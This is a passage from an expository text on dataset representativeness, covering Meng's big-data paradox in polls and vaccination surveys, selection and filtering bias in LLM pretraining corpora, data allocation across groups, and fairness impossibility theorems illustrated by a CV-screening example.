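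Elections provide real tests because survey estimates can be compared with the vote count. From a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400. The problem persisted in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that a poll's errors in estimating Trump's vote fell within the expected range in states with small samples, such as Vermont, but exceeded ten standard deviations in those with the largest, such as California and Texas.

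Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because every case in it has R = 1. A company also needs outside information, such as an official count, and if it had such information for every quantity of interest, it would have little need for the dataset.

### Vaccination surveys in 2021

The US vaccination campaign provided such a count. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's figures for adults who had received a first dose. The survey that Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey about 75,000 per wave, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos about 1,000.

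By mid-May the Facebook survey overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14, and the small panel by 4.2. The panel's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10 for estimating that rate. The result holds even if the official figures were off by 5% or 10%. But small surveys are not always accurate, since two of the three others that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the benchmark.

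The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users and did not correct for education or race, so people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse corrected for both, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Matching known proportions therefore did not remove the bias, which is consistent with Neyman's argument for random selection.

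The designers of the Facebook survey objected that they had built it to spot local outbreaks and changes over time, for which a constant bias does little harm, and not to estimate a national rate. In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), they calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) later found a median effective sample size of 15 for the US vaccination rate but 10,113 for its week-to-week change.

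Bradley and colleagues had already said that the big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Both sides can be right, because the median error in the weekly change was about 0.7 percentage points, which is small for one week but would add up to about ten points over 14 weeks. These results support Meng's earlier point that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

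### How text enters a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus is the very large, mostly web-derived dataset on which developers first train a general model. Its text is selected in several steps before training, none of them random. Bradley and colleagues observe that in a survey with several stages, the damage depends mostly on the first stage that breaks representativeness, when the population is still at its largest. For web text, that stage determines who writes online.

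*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a minority of active users produces most web content, and that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries are overrepresented among them. English, for example, is the language of about 26% of internet users, according to International Telecommunication Union estimates in *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), but it accounts for roughly 50–60% of web content, according to Nayeem and Rafiei's *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). The latter paper also gives the English share of some documented training mixtures, which is about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's Llama 2. Both models are older, and the developers of the strongest current models seldom publish such figures.

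Using a corpus that is 90% English to estimate the share of internet users whose language is English gives a squared error of about 0.41. Asking one randomly chosen user would give an average squared error of 0.19. By this measure, the corpus gives a worse estimate than one person, though corpora aren't built to count English speakers.

Nayeem and Rafiei also compared American with British usage in six open corpora, including Wikipedia and C4, a widely used web corpus. They estimated that 72% to 80% of the evidence distinguishing the two was American. Whether this is too much depends on the target population. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so American usage would be slightly underrepresented if the target population were only those two countries. But schools and governments in India, Nigeria and Australia also follow British conventions, and including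 those countries would make American usage overrepresented. A model built for general use has no single target population, so the question has no single answer for it.

The crawler, the program that finds and saves web pages, makes the next selection. Most developers draw at least partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) audited all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl. They sorted the text into 14 cultural topics and 19 world regions and counted a combination of topic and region as covered if it had at least 50 documents. All 266 combinations were covered, although the amount of text per region varied more than a hundredfold.

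Coverage looked worse when broken down by language within each country. British English had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546 and fell below the threshold on all 14 topics. Across all the language and country pairs analysed, about 10% of the combinations of pair and topic fell short. A pair could also have many documents but little variety. In 34% of pairs, more than half the documents came from a single website.

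The audit inferred regions from web addresses, which worked for only 26% of documents. Even its highest-confidence region labels matched the server's country in 22% of cases and the region declared on the page in 41%. Automatic topic labels matched human ones only 22% of the time, though the regional coverage result held when the researchers simulated errors at that rate.

### What filters remove

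Developers discard much of what a crawler collects, including spam, duplicates, offensive text and writing that a program rates as low quality. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use, in 12 corpora. One of them, C4, exists in versions with and without a block list, which removes any page containing a listed word. The list cut the whole corpus by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but it cut the documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Dodge and colleagues first reported this disparity in 2021.

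The 37% figure is uncertain, because three native speakers who read a sample confirmed fewer than half of the classifier's labels. Many of the pages whose labels they rejected were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The block list also had some of its intended effect, since the annotators found a smaller proportion of inappropriate and stereotyped texts in the filtered version.

Newer filters, which use trained models instead of word lists, have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of these filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to discard African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. FineWeb-Edu, the most strictly filtered corpus they examined, keeps only educational text. Although it has about five times as many documents as C4, only 15,907 are in African American Language, about a seventeenth as many as in C4.

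Different filters can push a group's share of a dataset in opposite directions. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) ran seven filters over Common Crawl samples and counted how often they removed mentions of well-known people. A filter based on a list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter that favours text resembling pages linked from Reddit removed 33.1% and 44.6%. If the paper's removal rates are applied to all the people it counted, the word list would lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. The paper's conclusion that filters affect women most is therefore true of the word list but not of the quality filter.

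A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at sentences rather than people. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the sexual-word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates show a disparity, but they overstate how much text about either group disappears because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content they reviewed.

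Such losses can affect how well a model works. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on data for models that handle images and text, cites a 2024 finding that keeping only English image captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but worsened performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, changes proportions differently, by reducing the influence of the most copied sources. A news agency report that appears on 500 sites may count 500 times before deduplication and once after it. Whether this makes the corpus more representative depends on whether the target population consists of texts as people encounter them or of distinct texts.

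Finally, developers choose how often to use each source in training, much as survey researchers give some answers more weight. In the weighted version of Meng's identity, weighting can reduce ρ, but uneven weights also reduce the effective number of cases. Bradley and colleagues give that number as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If half the documents count ten times as much as the other half, the effective number of documents falls by about 40%. That loss matters little for a corpus of billions of documents if the weights reduce ρ. But developers can only weight by characteristics they know, and three quarters of the documents in the FineWeb audit had no region label.

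Weighting the data to correct one imbalance can also create another. In an earlier version of that audit, Al Ghussin and colleagues included only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean appeared to have no coverage on any topic. Coverage appeared when they used all the English text. Reducing the English share would bring the mix of languages closer to that of internet users, but it would also remove much of the text from places where people write in English.

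### Averages and conditional patterns

Meng's identity concerns the average of a quantity, whereas a language model learns which words are likely to follow a given text. The number of English documents does not directly determine how the model continues a Portuguese sentence.

The identity can still be applied to each context separately. Suppose 60% of all passages about a town praise it and 40% complain about it. If a crawler misses nine tenths of these passages regardless of what they say, the model has less to learn from, but the proportions remain roughly right. If a filter for offensive language removes half of the complaints, praise rises to 75% of what is left, and collecting ten times as many passages through the same filter leaves it at 75%. Selection therefore distorts the proportions within a context only if it depends on what the passages say, not just on the context.

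So part of Meng's conclusion carries over. More text does not correct a filter that removes certain statements about a group, and a developer cannot detect the distortion by examining only the text that got through. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) similarly finds that collecting more of the data people produce while doing other things is a very inefficient way to fix sampling problems. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's identity to the common practice of adding data from other sources to a training set, and also warns that more data can mislead.

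The effective sample sizes do not carry over to training a language model. A corpus with an effective sample size of less than one person for estimating English use can still teach a model grammar, arithmetic and the history of Portugal. Meng described the definition of ρ for quantities other than averages as an open problem. Size also helps a language model in a way that the identity leaves out, because rare languages and topics may appear only in a very large corpus. An overall mismatch in proportions may do little harm when the model has enough examples of each context, but it matters more when examples are few and the model has to rely on patterns from other contexts.

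Proportions matter again when a prompt does not specify whose usage or customs it refers to. The likely continuation is then an average over everyone who might have written the text, weighted by how much of their writing is in the corpus. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models mostly wrote American English when the prompt asked only for English. Asking for British English shifted the output towards British forms but did not always remove the American default.

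## Does each group need its population share of the data?

Even with a fair sample of each group, a provider would still have to decide how much of the dataset should come from each group. Matching population shares seldom gives the lowest error, either on average or for the group on which the model does worst, and for some groups the share hardly matters.

### How a group's error depends on the data

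Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error on a group. If a dataset has n cases and n_g of them come from group g, then

error on g ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce. For the CV-screening company's Portuguese applicants, it might come from the names of Portuguese degrees. The second term shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever group the new cases come from, because some things, such as how people lay out a CV, are common to all groups. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because recruiters make inconsistent decisions. The constants σ and τ set the size of the first two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink. (Earlier, τ stood for the highest acceptable error. That limit is t from here on.)

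The formula is an approximation, but Rolf and colleagues derived something close to it for a simple case, in which outcomes in two groups depend on the same features in the same way but have different baselines. The error of an ordinary linear regression on group g is then about σ²(1 + 1/n_g), plus a term that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The 1/n_g appears because only cases from g help estimate that group's baseline.

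If the formula holds, the condition for group adequacy, err(g) ≤ t, becomes a minimum number of cases:

n_g ≥ [σ² / (t − δ − τ²·n^(−q))]^(1/p)

Suppose that the company's error on Portuguese applicants is 12% plus a term that falls with the square root of the number of Portuguese applications (p = 0.5), and that this term is 2 percentage points at 30,000 applications. The total is 14%, as in the earlier example. If the limit is 15%, the term can be as large as 3 points, so about 13,300 Portuguese applications would be enough. An error of 13% would require 120,000, and no number of applications would bring the error below 12%. None of these figures depends on Portugal's share of the target population.

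### The allocation with the lowest error

Population shares do matter if the provider wants the lowest average error over everyone. Let γ_g be group g's share of the target population and α_g its share of the dataset, so that n_g = α_g·n. Take the case in which τ is zero and the groups are equally hard, meaning that σ, p and δ are the same for all of them. Then

average error = σ²·n^(−p) · Σ γ_g·α_g^(−p) + δ

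With n fixed, the allocation affects only the sum. At the best allocation, moving a few cases from one group to another must leave the sum unchanged. The rate at which the sum falls as α_g grows, p·γ_g·α_g^(−(p+1)), must therefore be the same for every group. That makes α_g^(p+1) proportional to γ_g, and hence

α_g = γ_g^(1/(p+1)) / Σ γ_h^(1/(p+1))

where the sum at the bottom runs over all groups. A positive τ would not change this result, because the second term of the error depends only on n.

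Since p is positive, the exponent is below 1, so the groups' shares of the data are closer together than their shares of the population. Rolf and colleagues proved that any group of average size or smaller should get at least its population share.

If a minority makes up 10% of the population and p = 1, the best shares are in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3, so the minority should supply 25% of the data. The table compares this with proportional match and equal shares. Errors are in units of σ²/n and leave out δ.

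| Minority's share of the data | Error on minority | Error on majority | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional match) | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% (lowest average error) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% (lowest worst-group error) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Under proportional match, the error on the minority is nine times the error on the majority. Raising the minority's share to 25% cuts its error by 60% and raises the majority's by 20%. A developer who cared only about the average error would overrepresent the minority. With p = 1, equal shares and proportional match always give the same average error for two equally hard groups, however small the minority is.

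These figures depend on the assumptions. With p = 0.5, the best share for the minority is about 19%, and it approaches 10% as p approaches zero. If the groups are not equally hard, γ_g in the formula becomes γ_g·σ_g², where σ_g is a constant for each group. With p = 1, matching population shares is best only if the minority's σ² is a ninth of the majority's.

The calculation also keeps the size of the dataset fixed. If the CV-screening company reaches equal shares by deleting German and Polish applications, the first term of the Portuguese error does not change and the second term grows, as in the earlier example.

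### Experiments with five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online students and census records. They divided each dataset into two groups, such as patients under 55 and patients 55 or older. For each dataset they kept the training set at a fixed size, which ranged from 3,897 to 50,000 cases across the datasets, and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, with ten trials at each step.

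On the photographs, the average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. On the skin lesions, it rose when older patients made up less than 20%. The average hardly changed over a wide middle range of group shares in any of the datasets, but the error on each group could change considerably. A developer can therefore often reduce the error on one group without raising the average much. Giving extra weight to the scarcer group during training helped mainly when its share was very small, and it made predictions worse on the book reviews.

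The fitted constants varied. For the photographs, τ was close to zero, so each group's error depended on its own data, and p was about 0.5, so halving the first term of that error took about four times as many cases. For older skin patients p was 0.20, so halving the term takes 32 times as many. In the other three datasets τ was larger than σ for both groups, which suggests that the total amount of data mattered more than which group it came from. The formula for the best shares assumes that p is the same for every group, but p usually differed between groups, so the formula is a rough guide at most.

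A developer who doesn't know these constants can estimate them from a small sample. Rolf and colleagues took 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, trained models on subsets of different sizes, fitted the formula and computed the allocation that should minimise the error on the worse-served genre. On new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews, this allocation gave a lower worst-group error than either proportional or equal shares, without raising the average error. But the recommendations were unstable. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%, when the best share in hindsight was 7%.

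The formula also assumes that more data never makes a model worse. The skin images came from several studies, and in the largest, SONIC, every lesion was benign. When Rolf and colleagues tested on images from the other studies, a model trained without SONIC ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 90.5% of the time. Adding SONIC's 7,401 images to the training set lowered this to 89.0%.

### When a group's share makes no difference

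Rolf and colleagues had to train many models to find out how much each group's share mattered, and Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict this. They used four datasets: handwritten digits in red or green, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. Each had a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment is toxic. They first trained a model on a random part of the data. Then, for each characteristic that divides the data into two groups, they built eleven fine-tuning datasets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They ran each fine-tuning nine times, with three pretrained models and three random splits of the data.

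For each characteristic, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against a group's share of the fine-tuning data and recorded the slope, averaged over the two groups. Accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on the "yes" cases and accuracy on the "no" cases. A slope of 0.1 means the model was about 10 percentage points more accurate on a group when all the fine-tuning data came from that group than when none did. On the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of them for runs in which fine-tuning could change the whole model.

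| Dataset | Characteristic | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 0.129 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 |
| Comments | Whether they mention sexual orientation | 0.094 |
| Comments | Whether they mention race | 0.037 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.003 |

Random splits of the data, which should have no effect, gave slopes between −0.010 and 0.008, so the last three rows are close to noise. Sex mattered for skin lesions but not for chest X-rays, so a rule about the share of women in medical datasets would be useful only for the skin lesions. When Alloula and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each model, the slopes were much smaller, at most 0.020.

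They then tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit more from extra data: the group was scarce in the original training data, the original model did badly on it, or its "yes" and "no" cases are very unequal in number. The results supported none of them in all three real-world datasets. Scarcity had no statistically significant correlation with sensitivity in any dataset, while poor initial accuracy had one in two datasets and unequal labels in one. In the comments dataset, the correlations for accuracy and unequal labels were very strong (0.93 and 0.95 in absolute value), but they rest on only twelve groups. So the explanations may be right for some datasets, but a provider can't rely on them without checking.

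### The latent separation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer computes the prediction from that list. Alloula and colleagues proposed the latent separation hypothesis, which holds that a group's share of the data matters when the pretrained model represents the group differently from others, and matters little when the representations overlap. If a model has similar representations of X-rays from men and women with fluid around the lungs, what it learns from the men's X-rays will also apply to the women's.

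They measured separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They compared the groups separately among "yes" cases and "no" cases, so that a difference in how common the disease is would not count as a difference in how it looks.

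Their theorem covers a model whose representation is fixed, so that fine-tuning changes only the last layer, and a yes-or-no task with a fixed test population. Suppose that the distance between the two groups is at most ε for both "yes" and "no" cases. Let two versions of the last layer come from datasets that differ only in their allocation. Then, for either group,

change in accuracy on the group ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

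where both changes are absolute values. The proof is short. A last layer divides all possible representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. Because the groups are at most ε apart, the probability that a group's cases fall in the correct region is within ε of the probability for everyone. This holds for both versions of the last layer, which gives 2ε, and any remaining difference is the change in overall accuracy.

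The proof doesn't use the allocations, so the bound holds for any two last layers on the same representation. Low separation guarantees low sensitivity to a group's share, but the share may not matter even when separation is high. The bound is also loose. With ε = 0.05 and an overall change of 0.002, it allows accuracy on a group to change by up to 10.2 percentage points, far more than Alloula and colleagues saw when they retrained only the last layer.

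The measured distances also differ from the ε in the theorem. Alloula and colleagues computed the distance for each number in the representation separately and took the average. The distance between the full distributions is at least as large as the largest of these, so the average can understate ε, and a low measured value does not establish the theorem's guarantee. Small samples, however, inflate the measured distance. The skin dataset had only 1,000 test images, and even random splits of it were more than 0.25 apart.

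The case for the hypothesis therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Separation correlated with sensitivity in all three real-world datasets, and the correlation persisted (between 0.33 and 0.93) when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch. For the skin lesions, the correlation is based on about five characteristics. The researchers also trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty for separating groups, which reduced measured separation by 13% and the slope from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, which may have made the model less sensitive, so this is weak evidence that separation causes sensitivity.

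Alloula and colleagues used the idea to plan data collection for two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each already trained on more than a million images. They fed the models chest X-rays from a hospital dataset, measured how far apart the groups were in the resulting representations, and trained one new layer on 16,000 of those representations. The view and the type of scanner separated the images most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As expected from this order, balancing the data by view or scanner raised accuracy on the groups by about two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference.

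### When balancing helps and when it does harm

Adding data from a badly served group can help. After a 2018 study showed that commercial face-analysis software made more errors on some groups, companies collected more data on those groups and reduced the errors, often improving overall accuracy too, according to Rolf and colleagues. But "balancing" a dataset can mean either giving every group the same share of the data or making the mix of labels the same in every group, which is called joint balancing. A dataset with 10% Portuguese and 90% German applications is jointly balanced if the interview rate is the same in both countries.

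Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, found that whether joint balancing works depends on what causes what in the data. In their first experiment, a model had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones in images with a strip of red or blue noise at the top. The colour nearly always matched the label in the training data, so the model learned to rely on it. When colour and label were unrelated, its accuracy on the worst combination of the two was 38%. Joint balancing raised this to 84%. It also helped a model recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the men were blond. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%.

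Balancing worked for the digits because a digit's shape depends only on the digit, and the colour was related to the digit only through the group. When Schrouff and colleagues made the colour depend on both the label and the group, balancing no longer removed the misleading signal, and accuracy on the worst combination fell to zero. Balancing on the colour alone also left a gap when they added a second misleading mark, a green cross.

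A different problem arises when the input causes the label, as when the text of a review determines whether readers find it helpful. In an experiment with Amazon reviews, joint balancing raised accuracy on the worst combination from 9% to 40%, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 66% to 57%. CV screening has the same structure, because the recruiter's decision follows from the CV. Suppose that recruiters invite 10% of Portuguese and 20% of German applicants, and that the company discards rejected Portuguese applications until the rates match. This removes one mismatch with the target population but creates another, because the remaining Portuguese CVs are stronger, on average, than those that Portuguese applicants really send.

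In practice, extra data often come from a different source than the original data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from each of twelve US hospitals and then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. The increase in a group's share of the data had no statistically significant relation to the change in accuracy on that group, and the number of added patients from the group predicted the change no better. Accuracy did depend on which hospital the added data came from. On average, adding data from the best choice of hospital raised accuracy on Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, and adding data from the worst lowered it by 4.1.

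In a second dataset, adding emergency patients to the training data of a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy on Black patients by 4.2 points, but that figure is hard to trust because the urgent category contained only 17 Black patients. The best predictor of the change in accuracy that Tan and colleagues found was whether the new data brought the model's predicted rate of the outcome in a group closer to the actual rate. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that overestimates the rate by 10 percentage points must be wrong about at least 10% of the group.

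Even where equal shares work well, they are seldom the only good choice. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered datasets with four groups, each defined by a label and a second attribute, such as the type of bird in a photograph and the background behind it. In their mathematical model, equal shares averaged 92.1% accuracy across the groups, but more than 11,000 of the 117,649 allocations they computed reached at least 91.8%. Experiments with 343 allocations on each of four image and text datasets gave similar results, and some unequal allocations beat the equal one.

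Pan and colleagues also calculated which change in the allocation should improve accuracy fastest from a given starting point. In a test with 9,000 bird images, repeating the scarcer images until the four groups were equal in size left accuracy on the worst group at 37%, about where it started. Repeating them to reach the calculated allocation raised it to 54%. The figures for discarding common images instead cannot be right, because they put the worst group's accuracy under equal shares above the average for all groups. The method needs estimates of how easily a model can recognize the label and the second attribute, and the main analysis covers only attributes with two values.

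### What a regulator could demand instead of fixed shares

In the example with a 10% minority, average error is lowest when the minority makes up 25% of the data. A rule that each group's share of the data must be within five percentage points of its population share would forbid that allocation. A rule requiring equal shares would push companies to delete useful data. Alloula and colleagues warn against prescribing precise ratios, such as 35% women and 65% men, because confounders, noise and differences in how informative the cases are would make such ratios unreliable.

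A regulator that reads "sufficiently representative" as group adequacy could instead ask for an error limit for each group and evidence, such as a learning curve, on whether more data would help to meet it. The CV-screening company would train its tool with 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 Portuguese applications, keep the other data the same, repeat each run several times and report the errors with their spread. If the error is above the limit and still falling, the company needs more Portuguese applications. If the error has levelled off above the limit, more of the same data won't help, and the company has to improve the labels, the features or the model, or stop offering the tool in Portugal. Article 10(2) already requires the provider to assess whether the quantity of data is suitable, and a learning curve is a direct way to do so.

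The SONIC and hospital results suggest a second request, which is that the provider retrain without each source in turn and report the effect on every group. This would expose sources that do harm. If the model is too expensive to retrain many times, the provider could retrain only the last layer for both requests, though Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that this would understate how much the allocation matters.

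There is a case for one simple rule, that the training data should not omit or nearly omit any group on which the provider intends the system to be used. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, performance fell most sharply when a group was missing or nearly missing. But the sharp losses began at a share of 10% or 20% in two of their datasets and hardly appeared in the others, so no single minimum would suit every system.

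Measures of separation could help a provider decide which characteristics to examine first, but they should not count as proof that a group's data are unnecessary. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that companies could misuse their results to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups. They also point out that finding a model unaffected by the split between white and non-white patients does not show whether it is affected by the split between finer ethnic groups.

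Fixed shares are easier to check than a learning curve, because an authority can count records instead of having to trust the provider's training runs or repeat them. An error limit also works only as well as the labels used to measure error, because a tool can have a low error on Portuguese applicants by reproducing the decisions of recruiters who treat them unfairly.

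## Can representative data make a model fair to every group?

An error limit for each group counts all errors equally, but for a job applicant, missing a deserved interview is very different from getting an undeserved one. A tool can stay below the same limit in two countries even if most of its errors in one are good applicants it overlooked and most of its errors in the other are weak applicants it recommended. Fairness researchers have therefore written separate criteria for different kinds of error. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot meet all of these criteria at once, whatever data its developer uses.

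### Four criteria

Suppose that the CV-screening tool gives every applicant a score S and recommends those above a cut-off. Let D be 1 if the tool recommends an applicant, and Y be 1 if the applicant is suitable for the job. Four quantities describe how the tool performs on a group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who are suitable. (Earlier, p was an exponent.)
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of recommended applicants who are suitable.
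- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool recommends.
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of suitable applicants whom the tool misses.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines four criteria in these terms. With g for the group, they are:

- Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity: the tool recommends the same share of every group, so P(D = 1 | g) is the same for every g.
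- Error-rate balance: both P(D = 1 | Y = 0, g), the FPR, and P(D = 0 | Y = 1, g), the FNR, are the same for every g.
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, g), the PPV, is the same for every g.
- Calibration: a score means the same thing in every group. Among applicants with score s, the suitable share, P(Y = 1 | S = s, g), is the same for every g.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If most recommended Germans score far above the cut-off and most recommended Portuguese score just above it, a larger share of the recommended Germans will be suitable.

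These criteria became a public controversy in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was correct equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. In data on 6,150 defendants, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When the rates differ like this, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

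### Why the criteria conflict

The proof takes a few lines. In a group of N people, pN are suitable, and the tool recommends (1 − FNR) × pN of them. It also recommends FPR × (1 − p)N unsuitable people. Among those recommended, the ratio of unsuitable to suitable people is (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Therefore

FPR × (1 − p) / [(1 − FNR) × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

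FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the factor p/(1 − p) differs between them. It rises with p, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. The only useful exception is a tool that never recommends an unsuitable person, because its PPV is then 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group.

Suppose that 50% of German applicants and 30% of Portuguese applicants are suitable for some job, and that the tool has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in both countries. For 1,000 applicants from each country, the numbers must be as follows.

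| | Germany | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, recommended | 350 | 210 |
| Suitable, missed | 150 | 90 |
| Unsuitable, recommended | 150 | 90 |
| Unsuitable, not recommended | 350 | 610 |
| PPV | 70% | 70% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% |
| FPR | 30% | 12.9% |
| Share recommended | 50% | 30% |

To give Portugal an FPR of 30% as well, the tool would have to recommend another 120 unsuitable applicants there, and its PPV in Portugal would fall to 50%.

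The tool in the table also fails demographic parity. The share of a group that it recommends is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. This is the average of the recommendation rates for suitable and unsuitable people, weighted by their shares of the group. If groups have equal error rates but different base rates, the tool can recommend the same share of each only if it recommends suitable and unsuitable people equally often, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

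Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They used a stricter form of calibration, under which, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group must be positive cases. They also required positive cases to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for negative cases. No scoring method, including human judgment, can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

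Let x be the average score of the suitable people in a group and y that of the unsuitable ones. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If two groups have different base rates but the same x, they can have the same y only when prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0. When x = 0.7, y is 0.30 for German and 0.129 for Portuguese, matching the false positive rates in the table.

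If base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, but it will not necessarily do so. The simplest way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which does not help an employer.

### What a dataset can change

A dataset that matches the target population in both country and outcome has the same base rates as that population, 50% and 30%. A complete record of every applicant also has these rates, as does a random sample, apart from chance variation. The fairness criteria conflict because the base rates differ in the population on which the company uses the tool, so no requirement on the training data can make the model meet all of them.

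Joint balancing would make the base rates equal in the dataset but not in the target population, and the tool would lose its calibration. If the company deleted 400 of the 700 unsuitable Portuguese applications at random, about 60 of every 100 applicants with a 30% chance of being suitable would remain. Thirty of those 60 would be suitable, so the tool would learn to give such applicants a 50% chance.

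A tool can still satisfy any one of these criteria, and the tool in the table has equal PPV and equal FNR. The theorem also does not apply to group adequacy, which sets a ceiling on each group's error and does not require equality. The tool's total error is 30% in Germany and 18% in Portugal, so it passes with a limit of 30%. A regulator could also set separate ceilings for FPR and FNR without conflicting with the theorem.

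Representative data remain useful for estimating each person's chances accurately. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, whose developers built it from 452 Ohio defendants and which jurisdictions across the United States now use. If defendants elsewhere differ from those in Ohio, its estimates may be poor. (When results carry over from one population to another is a question in its own right.)

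Testers also need enough cases from each group to measure the criteria. A proportional test set of 1,000 people contains ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. If three of them are suitable, the measured FNR can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) finds that, in small groups, standard metrics often flag violations that are essentially noise. It proposes statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and show when there is too little data to detect a disparity.

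Better information about each applicant, such as the result of a practical test, also helps, because the conflict shrinks as prediction improves. If the tool had a PPV of 95% and an FNR of 5% in both countries, its false positive rates would be 5% and 2.1%. But a dataset can represent the population very well and still lack the information that would improve prediction.

### Allowing a tolerance

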